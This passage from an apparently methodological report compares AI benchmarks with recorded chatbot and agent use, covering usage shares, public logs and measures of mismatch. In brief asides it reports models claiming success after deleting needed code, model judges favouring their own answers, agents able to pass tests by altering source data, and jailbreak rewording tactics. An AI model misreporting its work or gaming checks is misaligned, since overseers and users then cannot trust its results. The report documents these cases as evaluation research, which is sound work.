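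| Programming | 4.6% (Signals, reported October 2026) | 35% (Claude.ai, February 2026) | OpenAI labels the topic; Anthropic labels the occupation, including mathematical ones |
| Writing | 21.4% (Signals, reported October 2026) | about a third (chat and Cowork, June 2026 edition) | OpenAI labels the request; Anthropic labels the product, including presentations |

The 46% for work on Claude.ai is the share left after subtracting personal use and coursework. The similar figures in the learning row may be a coincidence, because the two companies define the category differently. Anthropic classifies a student's request for an essay as coursework, while OpenAI would probably classify it as writing. If a retired person is learning Spanish for pleasure, OpenAI classifies that as tutoring and Anthropic as personal use.

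The two companies seem to have different customers, because definitions alone can't account for the more than sevenfold difference in programming. Converting ChatGPT's messages into conversations would probably widen the difference, since coding conversations tend to be long. Excluding private use still leaves a large gap, as computer tasks make up only 6.7% of Americans' work requests to ChatGPT. That category describes an activity and Anthropic's describes a group of occupations, so a programmer's request might count as problem-solving in one and as computing in the other. But it would take a great many such cases to account for the difference between 7% and Anthropic's 35%.

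Google's ATLAS study covers about 15 million interactions with the Gemini app, the Gemini API and AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search, as Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI in Science*. More than 86% of the conversational use was unrelated to formal work, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *逾億人次AI互動數據揭秘 谷歌剖析全球用戶使用習慣*. The comparable figures are about 68% for ChatGPT and, including coursework, 54% for Claude.ai. Google's sample comes from two weeks in April and omits its business products, for which the company keeps no logs, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. Work presumably makes up a larger share of use across all of Google's products.

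### The same profession on two chatbots

Differences between customers might shrink if the comparison covers only one kind of user. Anthropic and OpenAI both published studies of scientists in the first week of November 2026, so the two can be roughly compared.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions on consumer plans between 2 August and 30 September 2026. Data analysis was the largest category. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) puts it at 33.7% of sessions in chat and Cowork and 48.1% in Claude Code. Writing and communication made up 32.0% in chat and Cowork and 17.6% in Claude Code, according to a Korean summary of the full report, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Computer science accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions, although computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's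 researchers.

OpenAI's study found a different order. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing together made up more than half of the average scientist's messages.

The two companies identified scientists differently. Anthropic used a classifier to pick out research sessions from all its consumer traffic, whoever the user was. OpenAI started with people who had enrolled as academics in seven fields, from biology to mathematics, excluding medicine and the social sciences. The companies also averaged their data differently. Suppose one scientist sends 900 messages, all about data analysis, and another sends 100, all about reading. Pooling the messages gives data analysis 90%. Calculating each scientist's shares first and then averaging them, as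 Liao and colleagues did, gives it 50%. A few heavy users can dominate a pooled figure, which is appropriate for predicting how many failures a product will produce but misleading about the typical scientist.

In Anthropic's study, the number of requests for a task was also a poor guide to its importance. The 528 scientists surveyed ranked forming ideas and hypotheses first for its effect on research results, but it made up only 4.2% of sessions in chat and Cowork and 2.1% in Claude Code. The classifier may have filed some of this work under other tasks. A test weighted by usage would still include very few questions on it.

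The shares for broad fields are more reliable than those for specific tasks. On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, Anthropic's classifier assigned the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69%. Task accuracy fell to 64% when the transcript did not contain the label's wording.

### Weekends and tax returns

Earlier editions of the Economic Index each drew on a single week, but Anthropic sampled continuously for the June 2026 edition, which made daily and hourly changes visible. Personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On Claude Code, people worked less on backend architecture and data storage at weekends and more on games and quantitative trading. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for advice about sleep peaked around 5 a.m.

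Personal use swings by nearly 15 points within a week, about twice the apparent upward trend between November and February. Each of the older samples included a weekend, so the comparison between them is still valid. A sample taken only on working days would understate personal use by up to four points.

Some changes in what people ask are seasonal. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and fell sharply on the 16th. An evaluator who weighted topics by their share in May would give tax questions about an eighth of the share they had on 14 and 15 April, when most people were about to act on the answers. School work has a longer season, and in the Rutgers panel, questions about it climbed in late August and fell by half over the winter break.

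### How far a measured gap carries

A measured gap therefore applies only to the product, period, unit of analysis and labels that the analyst used. Suppose that 20% of the questions in a test concern programming. That is more than four times ChatGPT's share of 4.6%, but it is below Claude.ai's 35% and less than half the API's share. A developer who cut programming questions to match ChatGPT use would make the test less representative of Claude use.

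A measurement of real use stays useful longer when the gap it shows is large compared with how much use normally changes. A test set with 20% programming questions would still have too many for ChatGPT if programming's share of use there doubled, so an old sample is enough to show this. But if a test set had 40% personal questions and a one-week sample of Claude use had 44%, the difference would be smaller than the swing between a Friday and a Saturday, and would not justify rebuilding the test set.

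## Public conversation logs and tests built from them

Company usage reports give the share of each kind of request, but researchers need the requests themselves to build a test. Researchers outside the companies get most of these from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections that began in April 2023. They still use both as stand-ins for real use, to forecast how a new model will behave or to check how much safety prompts differ from ordinary chat.

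### Two logs from 2023

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models. One chatbot ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they accepted an agreement on data collection and then confirmed in a second window that the team could publish their conversations. The first release holds 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, dating from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024. Software removed names, phone numbers and similar details. The team replaced each internet address with a code, so researchers can link conversations from one address without learning the address itself.

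Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Their free website offered 25 models, and visitors could talk to one or compare two side by side. Visitors gave consent by accepting the terms of use. Almost half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model, and only 7,304 are with GPT-4. The release has no dates for individual conversations and no user identifiers, so researchers can't adjust for changes over time or group conversations by user, as *RAW* (2026) points out.

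Zheng and colleagues left offensive material in their dataset so that others could study it. WildChat kept growing until July 2025, but *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that the public version of its largest release contains only conversations that software did not flag as toxic. According to *Search Arena* (2025), the full release has 4.8 million conversations and the filtered one has 3.2 million, so a third are missing. The public version is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often people make harmful requests, because most of those requests have been removed.

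### Who used them, and for what

Zhao and colleagues expected their users to come largely from the IT community, because of where they hosted the chatbots, and from the Reddit forums where people shared the link. They also thought anonymity might attract people with requests they would avoid making under their own names. In the first release, at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic. A few people can account for much of this material. One jailbreak prompt copied from the internet appears 3,903 times, from only 211 addresses.

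In a sample of 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, 61.9% were about assisted or creative writing and 6.7% about coding. Chatterji and colleagues found that 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 were about writing. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, most questions concerned coding and software. The categories are not the same, but two free chatbot sites that opened in the same month could hardly differ this much in their share of coding if both represented chatbot users in general. Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted, which further complicates the comparison. *WildVis* (2024) found other patterns specific to one dataset, such as a cluster in WildChat of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

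In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) read 450 WildChat prompts about security and privacy and found that 10.2% tested the model's own capabilities and limits. People who came to LMSYS to compare two models presumably asked many test questions too.

People adapt to what a chatbot can do. The WildChat page offered a text box and a model without web search. In *Search Arena*, a collection of 24,000 conversations with models that could search the web, the average prompt is about a tenth as long as in WildChat. The age of the models matters for the same reason. Someone who learned in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could not do a task had little reason to keep asking, and later messages in a conversation respond to the old model's answers. From July to October 2023, WildChat consists mostly of conversations with GPT-3.5, because the team suspended the GPT-4 chatbot to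 save money.

### A public log beside private records

The best check on WildChat is *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares it with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among the least active users of each service, programming made up 5.1% of conversations on Copilot and 14.5% in WildChat. Creative writing was also less common on Copilot (3.5%, compared with 21.6% in WildChat), while travel was more common (3.2%, compared with 0.6%).

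WildChat's mix of subjects was closer to that of Copilot's most active users than to that of its least active. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from WildChat, which is 0 for identical mixes and higher for more different ones, was 0.19 for the most active users and 0.28 for the least active. Hicke and Tomlinson, who made the comparison, conclude that WildChat over-represents "power" users and does not reflect typical use.

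Part of the difference between WildChat and Copilot comes from the products themselves, because Copilot was attached to a search engine and simple look-ups made up 62% of its tasks at the start of the study period. It's also unclear how many of WildChat's users were "power users". About 95% of its addresses appear with only one conversation, but a heavy user of ChatGPT may have visited WildChat once, and a regular visitor whose address changed would look like several people. The comparison shows that WildChat's requests resemble those of heavy users, but not whether the same people kept coming back.

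The newest part of WildChat is the least like natural conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson stopped their main analysis at September 2024 because the later data contain huge bursts of templated prompts for tasks such as translation, which look more like calls from a program. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares WildChat's Australian conversations with OpenAI's Signals data, but cautions that the two datasets may differ in period, users and labelling.

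The count of single visits comes from *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 300 people to request their private ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donate them. The 138,000 conversations run from December 2022 to January 2026 and average 6.0 turns, compared with 2.6 among WildChat's most persistent users. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, much as in the Rutgers panel. Donors had presumably written most of their messages before they heard of the study, whereas WildChat's users knew that strangers might read theirs. But the researchers accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, and they will not share the histories, so nobody else can build a test from them.

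### Logs of agents at work

An agent completes a task by running commands and editing files, so a useful log has to record those steps as well as the conversation. The main public logs of this kind all concern programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and let it publish their work. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts). Requests for new code made up 12.1%, so a benchmark that covers only writing or correcting code omits much of what these developers wanted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) adds 14,789 sessions, from September 2024 to April 2026, that another tool had saved in public projects.

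SWE-chat's logs depend on developers saving the results, which favours sessions that went well. A model rated the logged sessions' success at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and missing from the logs, and each scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code. GitHub displays the full record of its cloud agents' work on public projects, including failures. The researchers gathered 635,886 sessions from May 2025 to September 2026 without asking developers to opt in. Nearly all of them come from GitHub's own Copilot agent. The data doesn't include private projects or agents that run on people's own computers.

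### How a log becomes a test

Kim and colleagues built their security and privacy test from the public version of WildChat. They kept the English conversations and removed duplicates, which left 2.3 million prompts. They then discarded prompts that began with known jailbreaks, as well as those over 7,000 characters, because they had found no relevant prompts that long in a sample. Two language models judged whether each of the remaining 1.7 million prompts concerned security or privacy, and a third settled disagreements, which left 14,727 prompts. In a check against human labels, 98% of the prompts the models selected were relevant, and the models found 86% of the relevant prompts.

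Two researchers read 1,659 of these prompts to collect 30 requests for advice in each of nine categories, 270 in all. For each request, two models drafted checklists of what a good answer should contain, and the researchers edited them into one. Three models then scored new answers from current systems against the checklists. The researchers averaged the three scores because two of the judges had rated their own answers highest. GPT-5.5 had the highest average, 8.67 out of 10. Rare categories count as much as common ones, so that average does not estimate the quality of advice across the questions in WildChat, let alone those on other chatbots.

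Earlier tests deliberately selected difficult tasks. *WildBench* (2024) chose 1,024 varied and challenging tasks from more than a million conversations. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to score prompts on how well they would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness, then kept 200 of the most challenging as Arena-Hard-200. Its successor, Arena-Hard, automated the search for hard prompts, and its developers measured how well the resulting set distinguished between models.

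Let P(x) now be a prompt's share of the log and s(x) the chance that selection keeps it. The test distribution is then:

Q(x) = P(x) s(x) / Σ P(x′) s(x′)

Suppose 10% of the prompts in a log are hard, and selection keeps half of the hard prompts and 1% of the others. Hard prompts will then make up about 85% of the test. A model that fails on 30% of hard prompts and 2% of the others would fail on 4.8% of the log but about 26% of the test. Weighting each test item by 1/s(x), where s(x) is the probability that prompt x is selected, would correct for this difference, but only if s(x) is above zero for every prompt in the log. The correction doesn't work for a rule that keeps only the 200 hardest prompts, because s(x) is zero for all the others.

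### RealClawBench: rebuilt tasks and automatic scoring

OpenClaw is a program that lets a language model use a computer's files and commands. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew 281 tasks from 76,155 OpenClaw sessions. Removing system traffic left 40,713 sessions. Checks for clear intent, duplicates and secrets such as passwords reduced these to 6,995, of which 5,260 had an outcome that a program could plausibly check. The team developed 414 of these into draft tasks and rejected a third after manual review.

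For each task, the team rebuilt the user's starting files and rewrote the request so it made sense alone and revealed nothing private. They also wrote a verifier, a program that inspects the files and output at the end.

To preserve the original mix, they drew candidates from the 40,713 cleaned sessions rather than the smaller high-quality pool, and set a minimum number for rare kinds of task. The final set differs little from the 76,155 sessions in type of task, number of user turns, tools available or number of tool calls. The largest Jensen–Shannon divergence on these four measures is 0.045, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The match is looser in the paper's comparison with other benchmarks, which presumably uses finer categories. There, about 27% of the set's tasks would have to change category to reproduce the original proportions, compared with 80% for SWE-bench, a widely used set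 of programming problems.

Even if the proportions match, the difficulty may not. Selecting for checkable outcomes removed failed or unclear sessions that had no verifiable result, which may have excluded requests that the original agent could not complete. Tasks that depended on private services were also more likely to drop out, and the team removed any that called for aesthetic judgement. Every session came from employees of the one organisation that ran this installation, and the tasks reflect their habits. For example, 18 tasks involve building a browser game in a single file, and 16 involve repairing code that crashes or will not compile.

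Claude Opus 4.7 did best among 14 models available in spring 2026, passing 65.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 65.0%, or about two tasks fewer. Repeating the process on later sessions produced 34 new tasks. GPT-5.5 led on these by ten points, but that is only about three tasks, so neither result shows which model is better.

The verifiers judge what a model did, regardless of what it reports. One task was to stop a program from revealing access tokens in an error message. Some models reported success after deleting functions that the program needed, and the verifier failed them. It also failed runs in which the model fixed the leak but left out a required line of confirmation, though a user might have forgiven the omission.

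### K-Bench: original requests and model judges

For *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 200 random sessions from about 18,000 on K-Dense Web, an agent for scientific work, and gave nine models the first message of each, word for word, with any attached files. They dropped the 22 sessions in which at least one model declined the request. They kept the other 178, or 89% of the sample, whereas only 13% of RealClawBench's cleaned sessions passed its filters for quality and a checkable outcome. About 70% of the K-Bench requests came with files, which WildChat could not record.

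These requests have no answer key, so three language models examined each run, opened the files it had produced and scored it from 0 to 10, where 8 means that a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04. The judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order but disagreed on how high the scores should be. Two judges scored two models above 8, while the third, GPT-5.6 Sol itself, scored none above 8. It scored other models strictly and rated its own work about 0.8 points higher than the other judges' scores would imply. No human scored any run, so nobody knows whether a scientist would accept work that the judges rate at 8.

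RealClawBench offers some support for having judges open the files. On its tasks, a model judge that saw only the final answer agreed with human verdicts 32% of the time, and one that also saw evidence of what the agent had done agreed 82% of the time. But that evidence included the verifier's results, which K-Bench's judges do not have.

K-Bench also departs somewhat from the distribution of real use. It omits follow-up messages and the scientific databases that K-Dense Web normally provides. It also drops refused requests, and so loses those nearest to the models' safety limits.

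RealClawBench scores its tasks consistently, but its results may not hold for the requests it excluded. K-Bench includes nearly all the requests it sampled but scores them less reliably. K-Bench's problem is easier to reduce, because scientists could grade some of the existing runs and compare their grades with the judges' scores. More work on RealClawBench's 281 tasks can't show how models would do on the excluded requests. Someone would have to take a random sample of the excluded sessions and score them another way.

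Rewriting allowed Lv and colleagues to publish their tasks, so anyone can run a new model on them. K-Bench's requests remain private because they are users' own material. K-Dense had already sent the requests to nine outside model providers without removing personal details. Its terms of service permitted this kind of evaluation, but it did not notify users individually. Outsiders will get the scores and the analysis code but will depend on K-Dense to test any later model.

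## Comparing a test set with recorded use

RealClawBench could match its tasks to real use because it started from recorded sessions. Most tests instead use questions that someone wrote or took from exams and software projects, so anyone who wants to know how much the mix of questions differs from real use has to measure it afterwards.

### One list of categories

The comparison needs a single list of categories that fits both the test items and the sampled use. If a company sorts its conversations by topic and a benchmark sorts its questions by school subject, the two sets of shares can't be compared category by category.

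If the list of categories is drawn up from the test set, it has no category for requests the test omits, and they are labelled "other". Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, avoided this problem when they studied a chatbot that answers students' questions at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. A Google tool had generated 1,851 test questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and a survey of 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. Annotators sorted the students' questions into 18 categories and fixed the list before labelling the generated questions. One category, the academic calendar, accounts for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones, so a list based on the generated questions would have missed it.

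The investigator then labels both sets with the same labeller and instructions. People label a random sample from each set without seeing the first labels, which shows how often the labeller is wrong. A category's share is its count divided by the total, and items that fit no category need their own line.

### Coverage and distance

Coverage is the fraction of real-use categories that the test includes at all. In the Warsaw case it is 17 out of 18, or 94%. An analyst can also add up the use that falls in the covered categories, which gives 92.5% of the students' questions. Neither figure measures how closely the test's proportions match those of real use, because one test question is enough to cover a category.

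Total variation distance measures the proportions. If P(c) is the share of category c in real use and Q(c) its share of the test, then:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no category in common. Here is an invented test with four categories:

| Category | Share of test | Share of use | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 10% | 50 |
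| Writing | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| Information and advice | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| Health | 5% | 10% | 5 |

The differences add up to 100 percentage points, and half of that is 50, so the distance is 0.50. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts each misplaced item twice, once in the category with too many items and once in the category with too few. To match real use, half of the test items would have to move from coding to other categories. Coverage is still complete, because all four categories appear in the test.

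A test set can also miss many categories and still be close to real use by this measure. Suppose real use has 20 categories, eight of which account for 0.25% of use each. A test that omits those eight and has the other twelve in the right proportions covers only 60% of the categories, but its distance from real use is just 0.02. If one of the eight is questions about drug overdoses, the omission may matter a great deal despite the small distance.

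Kucia and Gawlik measured a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.203 for the Warsaw questions. The four-category example above would score about 0.22, so the two mismatches are similar in size. A Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.2 is a much larger mismatch than a total variation distance of 0.2.

Any two samples differ a little by chance, and by more when there are many categories and few items. To see how much of the 0.203 divergence could be chance, Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions and compared each with the full generated set. The average divergence was 0.016, and 95% of the subsets had divergences between 0.007 and 0.031. Sample size therefore explains very little of the gap. The survey might explain more, since people may put less effort into a survey form than into a question whose answer they need, and several questions from one student are not independent.

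### Coarse and fine categories

The distance also depends on how fine the categories are. If the analyst merges coding with information and advice in the example above, the merged category has 80% of the test and 60% of use, and the distance falls from 0.50 to 0.20, because the test's surplus of coding cancels its shortage of information and advice. Merging writing with information and advice leaves the distance unchanged, because the test has too little of both. Since |a + b| is never larger than |a| + |b|, merging categories can reduce the distance but never increase it. Merging also usually makes coverage look better, because a merged category counts as covered if any part of it is.

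*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench with 14,603 sessions about code, taken from a sample of about 20,000 coding-agent sessions from June and July 2026. The distance between the two sets was 0.23 when they were sorted into broad technical domains and 0.53 when they were sorted into the finer activities within those domains, so the broad domains alone would make SWE-bench look like a tolerable match for what these people asked. Much of the difference comes from debugging, which accounts for 62.2% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14.2% of the coding sessions.

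Unlabelled items can change the result as much as the choice of categories. Shi and colleagues report a distance of 0.72 for the broad type of task. But programming makes up all of the labelled SWE-bench tasks and 53.1% of the labelled sessions, so the distance between the labelled items is only 0.47. The published figure fits if the 48% of coding sessions without a task label are counted as a separate category that SWE-bench lacks. This choice is defensible because those sessions are real use, but it means that a third of the reported distance comes from requests that the labeller could not place.

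Shi and colleagues also built their own test from the sessions. An algorithm chose 300 candidates one at a time, each time taking the session that best filled the remaining shortages in six sets of categories, including task type, technical domain and user's role. The distances from real use were between 0.006 and 0.023, but the algorithm was designed to produce small distances, and these figures describe the 300 candidates, not the finished test. The team then cut the set to 129 tasks by dropping trivial edits, requests that depended on systems it could not reproduce, and other unsuitable cases, while trying to keep the proportions.

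A test set can match real use on each set of categories separately but differ on their combinations. Suppose that half of real requests come from beginners who want an explanation and half from experts who want new code. A test set split equally between requests from beginners who want new code and requests from experts who want an explanation has the right shares of users and tasks, so its distance is 0 for user and for task separately. Its distance is 1 if the categories combine user and task, because it contains none of the combinations found in real use.

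A test set can include a category of questions and still omit much of what users ask in it. Class schedules account for 27.0% of the Warsaw students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. But annotators could match only 47% of the students' schedule questions to a page or document in the chatbot's collection. The rest needed live data or personal details, or were too vague. Every generated question has a matching document, because the tool wrote it from one. The test therefore omits about half of what students ask in their most common category, and only a finer division of the category would show this.

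### Agent benchmarks and American jobs

Usage records cover particular products, and none covers all the work people might give to agents. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used the US labour market as the standard instead. They gathered 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and analysed a sample of 10,288. GPT-5 matched each sampled task to every relevant entry in two lists based on O*NET, one of occupational fields and one of work activities such as getting information or coordinating with others.

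Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the listed fields and 85.4% of the listed activities. All the percentages for fields are multiples of 1/23, so the fields are apparently O*NET's 23 broad job families, and the benchmarks cover 13 of them. The same data would presumably give a much lower figure for the 743 individual occupations that involve computer use.

Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but employ only 7.6% of US workers. Management receives 1.4% of the labels and law 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. They suspect that benchmark makers, for convenience, favour tasks that are easy to state and whose results are easy to check.

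These shares count a task once for each field it matches, which is presumably why 10,288 tasks produced 19,179 labels. The sampling also evens out the benchmarks' sizes. WebShop has 12,251 shopping tasks and SWE-bench Pro has 731 programming tasks, but each contributes 300. Wang and colleagues stopped sampling a benchmark once new tasks added little coverage. This rule is sensible for measuring coverage, but it does not preserve the proportions of the full collection. The shares therefore come closer to describing a typical benchmark than a typical task.

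Employment is a proxy for potential use, so a programmer who sends an agent a hundred requests a day counts the same as a roofer who sends none. Recorded use also differs between products, which a single employment figure cannot reflect. A set of benchmarks made up largely of programming tasks differs greatly from the job market and from most ChatGPT use, but it may match use of Claude's API fairly well.

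Employment data have one advantage over usage records because they include work that people would hand over to a better model but do not ask current ones to do. But there is more than one way to compare a test set with the labour market. Wang and colleagues also weighted occupations by pay, which gives management a larger share than counting workers does.

Job titles are a crude way to describe a test. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, point out that a benchmark named after an occupation may sample only a small part of it. Tasks that look identical can also belong to different jobs. Compiling a table from several reports, for example, may be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit. They propose 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis and record-keeping, and ask benchmark makers to state which part of the work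 they score. In 13 of the 25 public Integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, they found that an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. Comparing shares would count those tasks as covering the activity, even though the score would miss a serious failure in it.

### Errors in the labels

Wang and colleagues give two accounts of how they checked GPT-5's labels. According to the main text, two people reviewed 90 random examples, and agreement was 90.9% for fields and 89.3% for activities. According to the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of fields and 93% of activities. In both accounts, reviewers disputed roughly one label in ten. The true rate of disagreement may be higher, because the students graded labels the model had already assigned, and people accept a plausible label more readily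 than they arrive at the same one independently.

Some of the disputes have no right answer. A task that asks for a music recommendation system could belong to media, because of its subject, or to computing, because someone has to program it. Such disagreements were most common in the benchmarks ColBench and GAIA. ColBench supplies 860 of the sampled tasks, more than any other benchmark, so how the model classifies such tasks could noticeably affect the totals.

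The effect of labelling errors on the measured gap depends on whether the error rates are the same in both sets. If they are, errors can shrink the gap but not widen it. Suppose a labeller mistakes 10% of coding items for something else and 10% of everything else for coding. A test with a true coding share of 60% then appears to have 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58%, and real use with a true share of 10% appears to have 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 40. An analyst who knows the error rates can recover the true share by subtracting the false-positive rate from the apparent share and dividing by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. For real use, this gives (18 − 10) / 0.8 = 10%.

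A labeller that makes more errors on one set than the other can create a difference where none exists. Test questions tend to be complete and clear, while people in a chat leave things out. Suppose that health makes up 10% of both sets, but the labeller recognises 95% of the health questions in the test and only 60% of those in the chats, where people may describe a bad night without mentioning any illness. If it labels nothing else as health, it will report shares of 9.5% and 6%, and the test will seem to have too many health questions. A labeller's accuracy on test items therefore doesn't establish its accuracy on real messages, so people need to check both.

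### Overlapping categories

The formula for total variation distance assumes that each item belongs to exactly one category. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used categories that overlap. They grouped work tasks from a Danish survey by hand into six capabilities and applied these to Anthropic's published data on more than four million Claude conversations. They coded the 100 most common tasks, which make up just over half of that use, and wrote an example request for each pairing of task and capability to check that the pairing was plausible.

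| Capability | Share of coded use |
|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% |
| Generation | 25.5% |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% |
| Summarisation | 16.6% |
| Data structuring | 4.0% |

The shares add up to 186.7% because one task can need several capabilities. Dividing each by 186.7 would make them sum to 100%, but then a request with three labels would count three times as much as a request with one. Coverage is a better measure for overlapping categories like these. Miller and Tang found that the benchmarks seven developers had used for recent models covered three of the six capabilities: technical assistance, information retrieval and summarisation. In a wider search, they found tests of generation but no widely used benchmark for reviewing work or data structuring.

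The size of the gap for reviewing work is uncertain because the figure of 58.9% of use covers only the coded tasks. Review's share of all use could be anywhere from about 30%, if none of the remaining use involved review, to about 80%, if all of it did.

A more serious problem is that Miller and Tang allowed a user's task several capability labels but gave each benchmark only one, for the capability it tests most directly. They count changing existing software to correct errors as both technical assistance and reviewing work. SWE-bench consists largely of such tasks, yet they list it under technical assistance alone. Under the rule for user tasks, SWE-bench would cover some reviewing work, leaving a gap only in proofreading, feedback on tone and other review that doesn't involve code.

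Hand-coding also has limits. The two researchers chose the six capabilities by discussing them until they agreed, which does not show how often other people would choose the same labels. They invented the example requests because Anthropic's data gave the names of occupational tasks but not the underlying messages. They acknowledge that sorting messages into occupational tasks may already have lost some of what users wanted. Developers may also run unpublished tests, which no review of public documents could find.

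### Safety prompts and ordinary chats

Comparing the texts directly doesn't require a list of categories. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public log from a site where visitors tried out different models. One method scored texts as similar if they shared words and word pairs, with rare ones counting more. The other used embeddings, which put texts with similar meanings close together.

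Word-based and embedding-based measures of similarity gave close results. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embeddings, while the similarity between benchmark prompts and LMSYS messages was 0.057 by words and 0.055 by embeddings. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks cover a narrow range of prompts and do not represent ordinary use. This is unsurprising, since their makers set out to collect harmful requests.

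The numbers are a weaker guide to the size of the mismatch than they seem, because any narrow set is more like itself than like a varied one. Five hundred real recipe requests from the same log would presumably resemble each other more than they resembled the whole log, even though all of them are ordinary use. A better baseline would be the average similarity between two random LMSYS messages, which Kaur does not report. On measures that compare whole sets of texts, AdvBench and HarmBench were also about as far from each other as from the LMSYS messages, so even two tests with much the same purpose can be that far apart.

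Similar wording is also weak evidence of a similar task. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" share nearly all their words, but one is about software and the other about a snake. Requests for the same thing can also share almost no words. The Warsaw students' questions average 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7, so a student might write "Timetable?" where the tool would produce a full sentence about class schedules. Embeddings handle such cases better than word counts do, but they also respond to length, tone and phrasing. This matters a lot for safety tests, because attackers deliberately reword forbidden requests by putting them in the past tense, translating them, encoding them or wrapping them in a role-play. A benchmark could contain the same request in plain words and look very different from the recorded attack.

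None of this shows how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack and that attacks have nothing in common with ordinary requests. A test that reproduced the real mix of attacks perfectly would have a total variation distance of 0.999 from real use as a whole, and a test made of random letters that nobody types would have a distance of 1. The distance would barely distinguish the best possible attack test from a worthless one, because ordinary requests make up nearly all real use.

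The useful comparison is between the test set and only the attacks in recorded use. A developer could start with the conversations its safety software flags, though these would include only attacks the software can already detect. Kaur considers building a public collection of real attacks more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

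## Estimating how much the mismatch changes a score

An unrepresentative test can distort one model's score badly and leave another's almost unchanged. The invented four-category test has a total variation distance of 0.50 from real use. Suppose two models take it, with these results:

| Category | Share of test | Share of use | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 10% | 95% | 85% |
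| Writing | 15% | 30% | 85% | 95% |
| Information and advice | 20% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Health | 5% | 10% | 60% | 60% |

Model A averages 0.60 × 95 + 0.15 × 85 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 88.75% on the test. Weighted by the shares of real use, it averages 81%. Model B averages 84.25% on the test and 83% in real use. A's score drops by 7.75 points and B's by only 1.25, because A is best at coding, which the test overrepresents. A buyer who relied on the test would pick A, even though B does better in real use.

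*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect tests to overstate performance more often than not. It describes a system that is reliable near known points and less reliable in the gaps between them. Users are more likely to land in a wide gap than a narrow one, and wide gaps have larger errors. A benchmark that counts every gap equally therefore understates the average error users encounter, by half in the paper's baseline case. Real users may partly offset this by giving up on tasks that a model does badly.

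### Weighting each item by its share of use

Reweighting is the calculation that turned 88.75% into 81%. If r(c) is the model's pass rate in category c, then:

Σ P(c) r(c) = Σ Q(c) × [P(c) / Q(c)] × r(c)

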